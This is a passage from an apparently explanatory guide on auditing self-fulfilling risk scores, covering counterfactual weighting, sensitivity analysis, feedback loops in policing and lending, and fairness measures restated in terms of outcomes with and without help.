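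The first component of their model is a conventional prediction model, which puts Jane's ten-year risk at her first visit at 16.9% if her current treatment continues. The second component applies the effect of any change since that visit, using estimates drawn largely from trials. Each extra unit of blood pressure multiplies the rate of new disease by 1.025, so a fall of 20 units multiplies it by about 0.61 and lowers her risk to 10.7%. Later visits start from the same first-visit values, so the model counts each benefit only once.

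The team built and tested the model on records of 4 million people in the United Kingdom. Its predictions differed from the outcomes by an average of 0.1 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points for a version that put the fixed effects directly into the main model. This result gives only limited support for the model because, for people whose treatment changed, the team calculated what would have happened without the change using the same drug effects it had put into the model. The test therefore could not show whether those effects were right.

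The same approach works in the running example. The records show a 70% risk without treatment among refused patients. If a trial found that treatment lowers risk by 30 percentage points, their risk with treatment would be 40%, assuming they would benefit as much as the trial's participants did. That assumption may fail because trials often have strict entry criteria, and refused patients may be the kind that trials exclude.

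### Recognising a failed overlap check

Sperrin and colleagues also tried Keogh and Van Geloven's method as an independent test of the two-component model. The model appeared miscalibrated, but they examined the weights before accepting that result.

Among men, 99% of the weights were below 10, but the largest was more than 3 million. The method needed people who had kept to the same treatment for ten years, and few had. Of 8,463 men who started on statins alone, only 551 stayed on the same treatment and under observation for that long. Among people who began with no treatment, ignoring what happened after they started a drug removed about half of the cardiovascular events but only 12–15% of the follow-up time. Doctors had evidently started treating the people most likely to have an event, and may have done so partly for reasons not in the records.

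The team then used similar weights to estimate the effect of statins, which trials had already measured. In the weighted records, statins appeared to raise cardiovascular risk by about 80% in the first year. For some ten-year estimates, the millions of untreated people gave an effective sample size of one. Sperrin and colleagues concluded that the exercise could not show whether the model was well calibrated.

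An auditor can copy these checks:

- Plot the chance of getting help separately for people who got it and people who did not, and look for ranges where only one group appears.
- Report the largest weights and the effective sample size for each band of scores, since a healthy total can hide a band with almost no helped people.
- If a trial has measured the effect of the help, see whether the weighted records reproduce it.

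Capping the largest weights makes an estimate look steadier but adds no information about the people those weights represent. In the British data, capping them at 100 or even 10 left the apparent miscalibration largely unchanged. Sperrin and colleagues prefer to exclude people who had almost no chance of receiving one of the treatments, for instance less than 1%. The result then applies to fewer people, and the auditor should say who they are. Keogh and Van Geloven likewise advise testing only courses of treatment that enough people followed.

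### How strong would a hidden reason have to be?

If the hospital's records omit kidney disease, every treated patient gets the same weight, and the estimated risk under help for the 900 refused patients is 30% instead of 40%. An auditor could not detect this mistake from the data. A sensitivity analysis measures how much the conclusion would change if refused people differed from helped people in unrecorded ways.

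Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, provide a version suited to audits. One of its simplest forms uses a ratio:

Γ = (risk under help of refused people) / (risk of helped people with the same recorded facts)

A ratio of 1 means that staff had no hidden reasons that mattered. The auditor chooses a plausible range for Γ and recalculates the result for values across that range.

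| Γ | Risk under help of the 900 refused patients | Harm from refusal | Extra bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 40 points | 360 |
| 1.33 (the truth here) | 40% | 30 points | 270 |
| 1.5 | 45% | 25 points | 225 |
| 2 | 60% | 10 points | 90 |
| 2.33 | 70% | None | 0 |

The conclusion that refusal does harm holds unless the refused patients would have been at least 2.33 times as likely to do badly with treatment as the patients staff chose. Rambachan and colleagues call such a figure a breakdown level. If this ratio, Γ, lies between 1 and 1.5, the auditor could report that refusal caused between 225 and 360 bad outcomes. This range leaves out chance error, which is considerable with only 100 overrides. If staff save their overrides for the most desperate cases, Γ can also be below 1, and refusal would then do more harm than the raw comparison suggests.

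Choosing the ratio takes judgment, because no formula can supply it. One guide is to leave out a recorded fact and see how much the estimate moves. If dropping the most important recorded fact is equivalent to a ratio of 1.33, a hidden reason would have to be far stronger than that fact to reach 2.33. Staff can also say how often they relied on information not in the file. Rambachan and colleagues show that two other kinds of data can narrow the range: a related outcome recorded for everyone, such as default on other loans, and the chance assignment of cases to decision-makers.

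One study applied the method to 372,346 personal loan applications at Commonwealth Bank of Australia. About a third led to a loan, so the bank could observe default only for those. Some applicants had turned down the bank's offer, perhaps because a competitor had made a better one, so hidden differences between applicants with and without loans could come from the applicants' choices as well as the bank's. If there were no hidden differences, a benchmark credit score would have an AUC of 0.637. If applicants without a loan could be up to 1.5 times as likely to default as similar borrowers, the AUC could be from 0.575 to 0.705.

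The assumption also affects who would get credit. The researchers built a second score on the cautious assumption that applicants without a loan could be up to twice as likely to default. If the bank lent only to the safest third, the two scores would lead to different decisions for about one application in ten.

### When a forecast stops influencing its own target

Forecasting separately for each decision, as suggested earlier, can stop a forecast from influencing its own target. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proves exactly when a causal graph guarantees this. The decision, together with the facts on which the forecast is based, must block every path from the forecast to the outcome. Then

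P(outcome | decision, facts, forecast) = P(outcome | decision, facts)

If a path in the graph remains open, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose a large Covid-19 outbreak will happen unless the government imposes social distancing, which it does whenever the forecast chance of an outbreak exceeds 50%. Any forecast above 50% will be wrong because distancing prevents the outbreak, and any lower forecast will be wrong because the outbreak happens. But the conditional forecast "an outbreak without distancing, none with it" is correct whatever the government does.

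When staff choose whom to treat for hidden reasons, a forecast can change the outcome rate among treated patients even if it affects patients only through treatment. In the override example, 30% of treated poor-outlook patients do badly when staff choose the 100 to treat. If a more hopeful forecast led the hospital to treat all 1,000, the figure would be 39%, because the mix of treated patients would change. Separate forecasts by kidney status avoid this problem, because the rates stay at 20% and 45% under either policy. An auditor who claims that a forecast does not influence the outcome rate it predicts therefore needs the same complete list of common causes that weighting requires.

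A forecast of how an action will turn out can't be checked if the action is never taken, and this can reward dishonesty. The paper adapts an example in which one action has a 50% chance of success and another has a 25% chance, and a decision-maker picks whichever has the better forecast. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy does better by falsely giving the first action a 20% chance. The decision-maker then chooses the second action, whose outcome is easier to predict, and never discovers the lie. Similarly, a company whose reputation depends on the accuracy of the risk score it sells could gain from pessimistic forecasts for patients who then never get treatment.

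If the paths are blocked and every decision still has some chance of being made, one round of retraining with enough data and a suitable model gives correct forecasts, and further rounds leave them unchanged. In the running example, the retrained model would keep estimating the risk at 40% with treatment and 70% without, as long as the hospital still treated some patients of every kind.

### What a strictly followed cut-off leaves

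If staff never override the score, no one above the cut-off is treated. Weighting then fails because it requires dividing by each patient's chance of treatment, which is zero for everyone in this group. Chen and colleagues make this point about hospitals that assign help by a fixed threshold on a risk index. Feng and colleagues give the example of a protocol under which a high enough creatinine level, a sign of failing kidneys, always triggers dialysis. The sensitivity ratio fails too, because it multiplies the risk of similar people who got help, and there are none.

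A model can estimate risk under help for people unlike anyone who got it, but only by extending a pattern beyond those who did. Suppose a hospital treats nobody over 60, and among treated patients the risk of a bad outcome is 10% at age 50 and 20% at age 60. An 80-year-old's risk with treatment would be 40% if risk rises by 10 percentage points a decade, but 80% if it doubles every decade. The two curves differ by less than one percentage point at age 55, so it would be hard to tell from the hospital's data which is right. If untreated 80-year-olds have an 80% risk, refusing to treat them causes 40 extra bad outcomes per 100 patients under the first curve and none under the second.

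Flexible machine-learning models have the same problem, but it is harder to see because no one has written down the curve. Comparing several equally accurate models on the refused patients, as in the study of ten coma models, would reveal it.

With a cut-off of this kind, an auditor may report how often refused people did badly without help, and may state that the organisation's records leave a worst-case range of 0% to 100% for how often they would have done badly with it. An estimate based on a trial, another hospital or an extended curve is acceptable if the report states the assumption beside the number, as in "40%, if these patients would benefit as much as those in the trial". The auditor cannot conclude from the missing data that the score is accurate for the people it excludes, or that refusing them help did or did not harm them.

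## Checking whether some groups bear more of the harm

An estimate of the harm to all refused people can hide that most of it falls on one group. The records may even seem to justify this imbalance. People do worse without help, so a model trained on the outcomes of a group that staff often refused will rate that group as riskier.

### How past refusals become a group's risk

Suppose a hospital serves two groups of 1,000 patients. In both groups, 40% do badly with treatment and 70% do badly without it. The hospital has always treated everyone in group A but, for no medical reason, only a random half of group B. The rate of bad outcomes in each group's records is

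recorded rate = share treated × risk with treatment + share refused × risk without treatment

This gives 40% for group A and 55% for group B (0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 70%). A model trained on these records learns both figures. If the hospital then refuses everyone scored above 50%, it refuses all of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with treatment | 40% | 40% |
| Risk without treatment | 70% | 70% |
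| Share treated before launch | 100% | 50% |
| First model's score | 40% | 55% |
| Share treated after launch | 100% | 0% |
| Rate of bad outcomes after launch | 40% | 70% |
| Retrained model's score | 40% | 70% |
| Bad outcomes caused by refusal after launch | 0 | 300 |

A before-and-after comparison would find only 150 of group B's 300 extra bad outcomes, because the hospital's old habit was already causing the other 150.

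Removing group membership from the model's inputs may not help, because other inputs can stand in for it. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 members of group B and 100 of the 1,000 members of group A live in the same district. The recorded rate of bad outcomes is 53.5% in that district and 41.5% elsewhere. A model whose only input is where patients live would lead the hospital to refuse everyone in that district, which is 90% of group B and 10% of group A.

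*Self-fulfilling prophecies and machine learning in resuscitation science* (2022), a review by De-Arteaga and Elmer, describes four ways self-fulfilling prophecies can arise or get worse. A model can learn doctors' mistaken beliefs if its developers ignore treatment decisions. Doctors and the model can then reinforce each other's errors. A wrong prediction can start a new self-fulfilling prophecy. And a decision to withhold treatment that was once correct can become self-fulfilling when medicine improves. The review doesn't estimate how common any of these are, but each could affect one group more than another. For example, if a new treatment works for a disease that is more common in group B, a model trained on older records will mostly harm that group.

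How an auditor fills in hidden outcomes could also affect groups differently. The ten coma models described earlier conflicted sharply on about a fifth of the patients taken off life support, so an auditor should check whether these conflicts are concentrated in one group.

### What the usual fairness checks find

One common check is equal calibration, which requires the model to be calibrated within each group. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) focuses mainly on measures of this kind. The first model in the example fails the check after launch, because it predicts a 55% risk for group B and 70% of the group do badly. The retrained model passes perfectly, although nothing has improved for group B.

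The score does fail two other common checks. One requirement of equal error rates is that, among people who did well, the score marks the same share of each group for refusal. Here it marks none of those in group A and all of those in group B. Equal selection rates require the hospital to treat the same share of each group, but it treats everyone in group A and no one in group B.

The hospital could defend the score by pointing out that group B's recorded risk is much higher. In general, a score can't have both equal calibration and equal error rates if the groups' outcome rates differ. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model for each group will usually have unequal error rates in such data, so a gap does not prove that the model is bad. This defence would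 be reasonable if group B's higher rate had other causes, but in this example the refusals caused it. If the hospital treated everyone, both groups would have a 40% rate, and a score of 40% for everyone would pass all three checks.

Recorded error rates can also match when the harm is very unequal. Suppose a hospital withdraws life support from 10% of group A and 50% of group B because of poor scores. Everyone who loses life support dies, so no one with a poor score is recorded as doing well, and the recorded false-positive rate is zero in both groups.

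Lenders can make a similar mistake when they check only accepted applicants. Equal opportunity, a fairness rule related to equal error rates, requires people who would repay to have the same chance of a loan in each group. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that the gap between groups is always zero among accepted applicants, because all of them received loans. To measure the gap among all applicants, the lender also needs to know about those it rejected.

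Filling in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions creates another problem. When a lender compares two groups' ability to repay, Valdrighi and colleagues show that

gap the lender sees = true gap + (rejection rate × prediction error in one group) − (rejection rate × prediction error in the other)

where the errors are averages among rejected applicants. Suppose the model underestimates rejected applicants' chance of repaying by 10 percentage points in both groups, and the lender rejects 20% of group A and 60% of group B. Group A then looks 2 points less likely to repay than it really is, and group B 6 points. The same prediction error therefore does more damage to the reputation of the group that the lender rejects more often.

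### Restating the measures

Each check can be restated in terms of what would happen if people got the help.

| Measure | Usual version | Restated version | Restated result for the retrained score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal calibration | In each group, the score matches the recorded rate of bad outcomes | In each group, the score matches the rate if everyone got help | Correct for A, 30 points too high for B |
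| Equal error rates | Among people who did well, the score marks the same share of each group for refusal, and likewise among people who did badly | The same, but among people who would do well or badly with help | Among people who would do well with help, 0% of A and 100% of B marked for refusal |
| Equal selection rates | The same share of each group gets help | The same share gets help among people who would benefit equally | 100% of A and 0% of B, although both would benefit by 30 points |

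These versions suit a gate that refuses people with poor prospects. If the gate favours people in greatest need, the first two versions should use the risk people face *without* help, because the score should predict that risk.

Even a score that passes the restated calibration and error-rate checks can harm one group more than another. Suppose groups A and B both have a 40% risk of a bad outcome with treatment, but without it the risk is 50% in A and 70% in B. If the hospital refuses treatment to a random half of each group, the refusals cause 50 bad outcomes per 1,000 people in A and 150 in B. An auditor should also report this number for each group, calculated by multiplying the share refused by the average amount treatment would have reduced their risk.

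The methods in the previous section can estimate the benefit, but the auditor has to check for overlap in each group separately. Once the hospital in the two-group example refuses all of group B, an auditor without older records or outside evidence would have to assume that treatment works equally well in both groups.

### Measuring fairness against the decision not taken

*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) restates fairness measures in terms of what would happen without help, for scores used to direct help to people at high risk. It gives the example of a model that perfectly predicts which pupils will fail an exam without a tutor. Everyone who gets a tutor passes, but the sessions clash with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. Some boys who would have failed without a tutor, as the model predicted, therefore pass.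 They count as false positives when the predictions are compared with the exam results, so the model seems unfair to boys even though it made no mistakes.

They also proved that equality on recorded outcomes guarantees equality on counterfactual outcomes only under strict conditions. The simplest set requires, among other things, that people who would face the same risk without help were equally likely to get help in both groups, and that both groups do equally well with help. The first requirement is unlikely to hold if staff have discriminated in the past, and the second is unlikely to hold if the help suits one group better.

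A simulation with 100,000 people showed that adjusting a score to make it look fair can go wrong. Two groups had identical needs and benefited equally from help, but 71% of one group received it and only 40% of the other. The researchers then used a standard method to equalise the recorded error rates.

| Average error in the score | Group helped more often | Group helped less often |
|---|---|---|
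| People who would do badly without help, before adjustment | 50% | 50% |
| The same people, after adjustment | 58% | 64% |
| People who would do well without help, before adjustment | 33% | 33% |
| The same people, after adjustment | 30% | 34% |

The original score treated the groups alike. After the adjustment, the score underestimated risk among people who needed help, and it did so by more in the group that had already received less help. A later paper, *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2020), proposes adjusting scores to equalise counterfactual error rates across groups instead.

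Coston and colleagues also studied more than 30,000 calls to Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline. They compared an ordinary model, which predicted the risk of another call within six months, with one that predicted what that risk would be if nobody investigated the first call. Judged by recorded outcomes, the second model seemed poorly calibrated by race, because the county had investigated more of the calls about Black families and the investigations had reduced the risk of another call. After adjusting for the investigations, they found that the second model was well calibrated for Black and white families, while the ordinary model underestimated the risk for both.

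The difference could affect which children get help. If the county investigated half of all calls, as it did at the time, the ordinary model would catch just over half of the cases in which a child was later removed from home, and the other model would catch 73%. The researchers did not test the fairness adjustment on these data because the recorded rates were already balanced by race, so the evidence that such an adjustment can backfire comes from the simulation and the proofs.

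*Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (2025) describes research on intensive care in which standard measures could hide unequal allocation of care, or even reverse its apparent direction. The research compared Indigenous with non-Indigenous patients in Australia, and African-American with White patients in the United States.

### When neglect makes people look healthy

In the two-group example, past refusals made group B look riskier. If the score predicts spending or use of services, neglect can instead make people look as if they need little help.

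*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial score that US health systems used to choose patients for a programme of extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether they would benefit.

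The score predicted healthcare costs, which the health systems treated as a measure of need. But these systems had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. In the study's data, Black patients had 58% more active chronic illnesses on average, yet their care cost only 12% more. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

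PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased* reports that researchers retrained the algorithm on health data and reduced the bias by 84%. The original algorithm had not accounted for nearly 50,000 chronic conditions among Black patients.

The score predicted costs about equally well for both races, so an audit of its accuracy would not have found the problem. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, published in 2026, argues that the model would also have passed a conventional validity check, because cost is a reliable measure of how much care people use. An auditor first has to ask whether past decisions affected the outcome the score predicts. If they did, calibrating the score to that outcome in each group will preserve the effects of those decisions.

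Changing the predicted outcome doesn't guarantee that help reaches the people who need it. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity*, also from 2026, notes that enrolment depends on contact, trust, language and patients' ability to deal with the health system. It proposes regular reports comparing each group's enrolment with its clinical need.

The 2019 study used a count of chronic illnesses to show that Black patients had to be sicker to qualify for the programme. That count cannot test health systems' assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme. It also doesn't show how many bad outcomes the programme would have prevented among the Black patients it missed. A trial could measure how many bad outcomes the programme prevents in each group.

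### Fairness rules that can leave a group worse off

If equal selection rates would have protected group B, it may seem that organisations should simply adopt them as a rule. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, showed that this can backfire in lending. In their model, a repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score by 75 points and a default lowers it by 150. If p is the chance of repayment, a loan changes the score on average by

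75p − 150(1 − p)

A borrower's score rises on average only if p, the probability of repayment, is above 67%. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan needs p to be above 80%. Lending to people with p between 67% and 80% would therefore cost the bank money but raise their scores on average. Below 67%, lending would cost the bank money and lower borrowers' scores on average.

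The researchers applied the model to 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. When the bank's losses were set at four times its gains, a rule requiring equal selection rates led it to make so many risky loans to Black applicants that their average score fell. Neither the equal opportunity rule nor maximising profit lowered their average score. When the bank's losses were ten times its gains, none of the rules did.

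The model assumes that refusal has no effect on a person's score, an assumption an auditor needs to question. The researchers explain how to relax it by subtracting the effect of refusal from the effect of a loan. For instance, if refusal lowered people's scores by an average of 30 points, a loan would be better than refusal for anyone with a repayment chance above 53%, so fewer loans would count as harmful.

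They also found that fairness rules help in more situations when the bank underestimates a group's ability to repay. Inherited self-fulfilment creates this kind of error. In the two-group example, the hospital could equalize selection rates by treating everyone, which would undo the harm, or by refusing everyone, which would not.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, revisited the question by comparing policies after each had changed the population. A fairer lending policy usually costs the lender money when judged on the population before launch, but it can be better for both sides after launch. If the policy is designed to help the worst-off group and never lowers anyone's acceptance rate, this happens when lending to disadvantaged applicants at the lender's break-even point makes them less costly to the lender in future than rejecting them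 would. If the policy is designed for equality and may lower the other group's acceptance rate, the lender's gain on the disadvantaged group must also outweigh its loss on the other group.

This qualifies the 2018 result without overturning it, since both results depend on how loans and refusals change people's prospects. Valdrighi and colleagues also warn that a lender's classification errors can fall after it launches a policy because applicants have become less able to repay. People who will almost certainly default are easier to classify correctly than people who might repay, so a fall in errors is not evidence that a group is better off.

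### Groups that officials watch more closely

Sometimes a score changes what officials record about a group more than it changes what the group's members do. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of red and black balls, in which each colour represents one of two areas.

1. Draw a ball, send the police officer to the area of that colour, and put the ball back.
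2. If the officer discovers a crime, add another ball of the same colour.
3. Repeat every day.

If officers find crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to a second, every patrol in the urn model eventually goes to the second area. If the rates are equal, the long-run split of patrols depends on chance and on the balls in the urn at the start, so the police never learn that the rates are equal.

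The researchers also ran the model with estimates of drug crime in Oakland, California. Allocating officers in proportion to crime would have sent 56.7% of them to the area with more crime of the two studied, but the model eventually sent 100%. Including crimes reported by residents reduced the problem but did not remove it. When reported and discovered crimes are weighted equally, their formula gives the higher-crime area about 60% of patrols.

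Their remedy is to weight the data by randomly discarding some of the discovered crimes before updating the model. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the police discard 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in the other area. In simulations this restored roughly the right split, including when the researchers applied it to the data going into PredPol, a commercial policing system. The remedy assumes that officers discover crime, and residents report it, in proportion to how much there is, and the researchers warn that it might fail otherwise.

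The patrols in this model do not cause crime, so the prediction comes true only in the records. But those records can still harm people if they feed a bail or parole score. When an outcome depends on surveillance, an auditor should compare how closely officials watch each group, for example by counting patrols or parole meetings. Otherwise the auditor could mistake a difference in supervision for a difference in behaviour.

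### Do the restated measures assume too much?

Critics can object to accusing an organisation of unfairness based on estimates that depend on untestable assumptions. Coston and colleagues accept that no one can test their main assumption, which is that the records contain everything that affected both the decision and the outcome. This assumption may also be less accurate for one group than another, for instance if doctors write shorter notes about patients who don't speak their language.

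Using recorded outcomes to judge who should get help also requires an assumption. Before launch in the two-group example, 40% of treated members of group B did badly, compared with 70% of refused members. The ordinary check uses the recorded average, 55%, as the group's risk. That is the correct risk with treatment only if treatment would have made no difference on average to the refused members. Their risk with treatment would then be 70%, which is 1.75 times that of the treated members, so the sensitivity ratio from the previous section would have to be 1.75.

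An auditor can report results for a range of ratios. If the ratio for group B lies between 1 and 1.5, the group's risk with treatment is between 40% and 50%, and refusing treatment to the whole group causes between 200 and 300 bad outcomes per 1,000 people. The auditor should set the range separately for each group. If the harm to group B exceeds the harm to group A throughout both ranges, the finding that group B bears more harm does not depend on one precise assumption.

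The proofs that recorded measures can mislead also hold when the records omit some reasons for a decision. These missing reasons make the restated measures harder to estimate, but they do not make the usual measures valid. Pfohl and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025 about data that leave out part of the population. With such data, comparisons of accuracy between groups and more refined statistical tests may both be invalid unless the auditor states how people came to be included.

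Some criticism of counterfactual fairness concerns a different idea, which is to compare a decision with the one the person would have received if they had belonged to another group. That requires assumptions about how race or sex has affected someone's whole life. Coston and colleagues point out that it can also lead to bad decisions. If a girl is likely to fail because her family and teachers gave her less support than they would have given a boy, treating her as if she had been a boy might deny her a tutor. The restated measures vary only the decision about help, which an organisation can sometimes randomise.

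### Small groups

Comparing harm between two groups requires four outcome rates, one with help and one without for each group. If each rate is near 50% and based on 100 people, the difference in benefit between the groups has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Reducing it to 10 points requires about 400 people per rate. An audit that finds no significant difference for a small group should therefore report the whole confidence interval.

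If a group is small, the auditor can combine data from several years or hospitals where the rules and the help were similar, or sample more people from that group. Choosing a few groups in advance limits false alarms, because testing 20 groups at the 5% threshold would produce one false alarm on average even if the score treated all of them alike.

A small sample may be enough to identify a biased outcome measure but not to estimate how much each group would gain from help, which is harder. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a 2025 study, revisited the choice between predicting healthcare costs and predicting illness. It reports that a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the less biased outcome.

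### Missing demographic data

An organisation that never recorded people's race, language or disability cannot use the lack of data as evidence that its score harms all groups equally. It could ask people to volunteer the information, or link its records to another source that has it. If neither is possible, an auditor can compare districts, or estimate group membership from details such as address.

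When an auditor has to estimate which group people belong to, the gap between groups usually looks smaller than it is. Suppose refusals cause 300 bad outcomes per 1,000 people in group B and none in group A. If the groups are the same size and the auditor puts a random 20% of each in the wrong one, the audit will show 240 per 1,000 in group B and 60 in group A, a gap of 180 instead of 300. If the errors are not random, they could distort the gap in either direction.

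Missing data can distort an audit more when the decision affects which data are missing. Suppose a hospital asks about ethnicity only on admission, so it has no answer for anyone it refused. An audit limited to complete records will then find no refusals in group B. The auditor should first compare the share of missing answers among people who were helped and people who were refused. If it differs, the auditor can calculate the result twice, once with all the unknown people in group A and once with all of them in group B, to see how much the conclusion depends on which group they belong to.

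## Reaching a verdict and changing the rule

By this stage an auditor may have estimates of how much the score reduces people's chance of getting help, how much that help would have lowered their risk, and how the harm differs between groups. Before recommending a change, the auditor has to decide separately whether the score is self-fulfilling, whether its use is harmful, and whether the refusals are unjustified, because any of these can be true without the others.

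Using a score is harmful if it leaves people worse off than another policy would have, and the auditor must name that policy. Refusals are unjustified if the organisation has no good reason for them, such as scarcity or the person's own wishes.

| Case | Self-fulfilling? | Harmful? | Unjustified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital that used to treat everyone refuses 1,000 poor-outlook patients, although it has room for them | Yes | Yes, 300 more bad outcomes | Yes, unless it has some other good reason |
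| The same hospital stops treating the good-outlook group instead | No, these patients do worse than predicted | Yes, 100 more bad outcomes | Yes, unless it has some other good reason |
| A scarce treatment goes to 100 patients who gain 30 points each, not to 100 with poor scores who would gain 10 | Yes, for the refused patients | Yes for them, but 20 fewer bad outcomes overall | Probably not |
| A lender rejects people who would have repaid and who can borrow elsewhere on the same terms | No, refusal only hides the repayment | Hardly | Yes, the score gives no good reason to reject them |

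The auditor can, in principle, reach either of the first two verdicts from data alone. The third depends partly on values, so the auditor should check the facts behind the stated reason and leave the value judgment to the people responsible for the policy. If a hospital blames a shortage of beds, the auditor can check its weekly supply figures to see whether beds stood empty while it was refusing patients.

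### Combining the evidence on the two links

For each link, the auditor chooses in advance the smallest effect that would matter, say 5 percentage points, then compares it with the 95% confidence interval. If the whole interval is above 5 points, the evidence for the link is strong. If the whole interval is below 5 points, the link is too weak to matter. If the interval includes 5 points, or the result rests on an assumption that nobody can check, the link is unclear.

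The table applies to gates that refuse people with poor scores.

| | Help clearly lowers refused people's risk | Help makes little difference | Effect of help unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Score clearly cuts the chance of help** | Self-fulfilling | Not self-fulfilling for this outcome | Cannot be determined, because nobody knows what the refusals do |
| **Score makes little difference** | No new self-fulfilment, but inherited self-fulfilment if the model learned from earlier refusals | Not self-fulfilling | No new self-fulfilment; inherited self-fulfilment cannot be determined |
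| **Effect of the score unclear** | Cannot be determined: refusals do harm, but the score may not be the cause | Not self-fulfilling for this outcome | Cannot be determined |

When both links are strong, multiplying the lower ends of the two intervals together, and then the upper ends, gives a rough range for the harm. If the score cuts the chance of treatment by 20 to 30 percentage points and treatment lowers risk by 10 to 50 points, the group's risk rises by 2 to 15 points, or 20 to 150 extra bad outcomes per 1,000 people. If each interval has a 95% chance of containing its true value, this range has at least a 90% chance of containing the true harm.

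Louisiana's parole score belongs in the top right cell. A poor score certainly blocks a hearing, but studies from other places have found conflicting results on whether refusing parole makes people reoffend. For nH Predict, both links are unclear. In the Utah bail trial, recommendations against release hardly changed judges' decisions, so the tool caused few or no additional refusals.

The verdict can also depend on which outcome the score predicts. Among cardiac-arrest patients with two or more signs of severe brain damage, continued life support would have kept some alive, but only with severe disability. So for these patients, a score that predicts death would be self-fulfilling, but one that predicts "no good recovery" would not.

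### False alarms and missed cases

Suppose a neighbouring hospital closes a month after the launch, and sicker people begin to arrive. Bad outcomes among poor-outlook patients rise to 50%, against a predicted 40%. If the hospital is still treating all of these patients, lost treatment cannot be the cause. An auditor who hadn't counted the treatments would wrongly conclude that the score was causing bad outcomes, because a self-fulfilling score produces the same kind of calibration gap.

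Testing many groups also produces more false alarms. Suppose auditors examine 100 scores, of which 20 are self-fulfilling. With one test per score, a 5% threshold and 80% power, they flag 16 of the self-fulfilling scores and 4 of the harmless ones. If they test five separate groups for each score and report any significant result, the chance of a false alarm on a harmless score rises from 5% to about 23%. They would flag about 18 harmless scores, nearly as many as the real cases they catch.

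An auditor can miss a real case by starting too late in the process. Suppose family doctors can see the score and stop referring some of the patients who have poor ones. Before launch, they referred 800 of 1,000 such patients, and the hospital treated 720. After launch, they refer 400 of 1,000, and the hospital treats 360. The hospital treated 90% of referred patients in both periods, so an auditor who checks only that rate will see no change. But 360 fewer patients are treated. If treatment would have lowered their risk of a bad outcome by 30 percentage points, 108 more of them have one.

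Harm can also show up in an outcome that the organisation doesn't track. In the South African lending trial, applicants marked for approval were more likely to be in work months later. The lender could not have learned this from its repayment records.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Evidence | Cost | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay irreversible refusals | Fairly good for coma, where later tests gave fewer false predictions of a poor outcome | Beds, staff and money during the wait | The person may survive in a condition they would have refused |
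| Reserve some places by lottery | Strong as a way to measure what the help does | The benefit other people would have had from those places | Chance decides between people whose claims may differ |
| Allocate by expected benefit | Sound in principle, but only as good as the estimates of benefit | Trials or careful analysis of records | It can pass over the people who are worst off |
| Mark refused cases in the data | Mostly simulations | A few extra fields in each record | It does nothing for people the organisation refuses now |
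| Show a range instead of one number | Equally accurate models can disagree widely, but whether ranges improve decisions is uncertain | Low | Staff may ignore the range or act on its worse end |
| Withdraw the score | Stops new harm only if staff also drop the habits it taught them | Loss of any useful forecasts | Staff judgement may be no better, and is harder to audit |

Delaying a decision makes more sense when nobody can undo it. A job service that can still offer training next month has less reason to delay, and could instead set a date to review each refusal.

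A lottery can do little harm. Suppose the hospital in the running example has 1,000 places and gives them all to the good-outlook group. Reserving 50 for randomly chosen poor-outlook patients would cause about 5 extra bad outcomes in the good-outlook group and prevent about 15 in the poor-outlook group. If treatment turned out to do nothing for poor-outlook patients, the hospital would have learned this, but with about 5 extra bad outcomes and none prevented.

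Staff mark refused cases by recording whether they offered the help, whether the person received it, who decided and why, and which version of the score they saw. When developers retrain the model, they can then treat the outcome each of these people would have had with help as unknown. Deleting these cases instead is risky because Schubert and colleagues found that it can reverse the score's ranking.

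If doctors saw a range instead of a single number, they could tell when a forecast depends on the developer's choice of method, as it did in the comparison of ten coma models. But for kinds of patients whom nobody has treated, a range that reflects the full uncertainty may be so wide that staff can conclude only that they shouldn't rely on the score.

Withdrawing the score works best when the harm is new. If the hospital used to treat everyone and goes back to doing so, withdrawal prevents all 300 extra bad outcomes. If the hospital had already refused the poor-outlook group for decades, withdrawal changes nothing unless staff also start treating these patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that an organisation can also withdraw a good score if it watches only predictive performance.

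When the verdict is "cannot be determined", delay and a lottery have an advantage over the other remedies because they give some people help they would otherwise have lost and also produce the missing outcomes.

### Allocating by benefit, and the people who are worst off

In the running example, the patients with the most to gain also have the worst outlook, so the hospital doesn't have to choose between preventing the most harm and helping the people who are worst off.

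Allocating help by benefit instead of risk can prevent more bad outcomes but leave the patients at highest risk without help. Suppose a clinic has 100 places and two groups of 100 patients. Help lowers the risk of a bad outcome from 90% to 80% in the first group and from 40% to 20% in the second. Allocating by benefit gives every place to the second group and results in 110 bad outcomes, 10 fewer than if the first group got the places.

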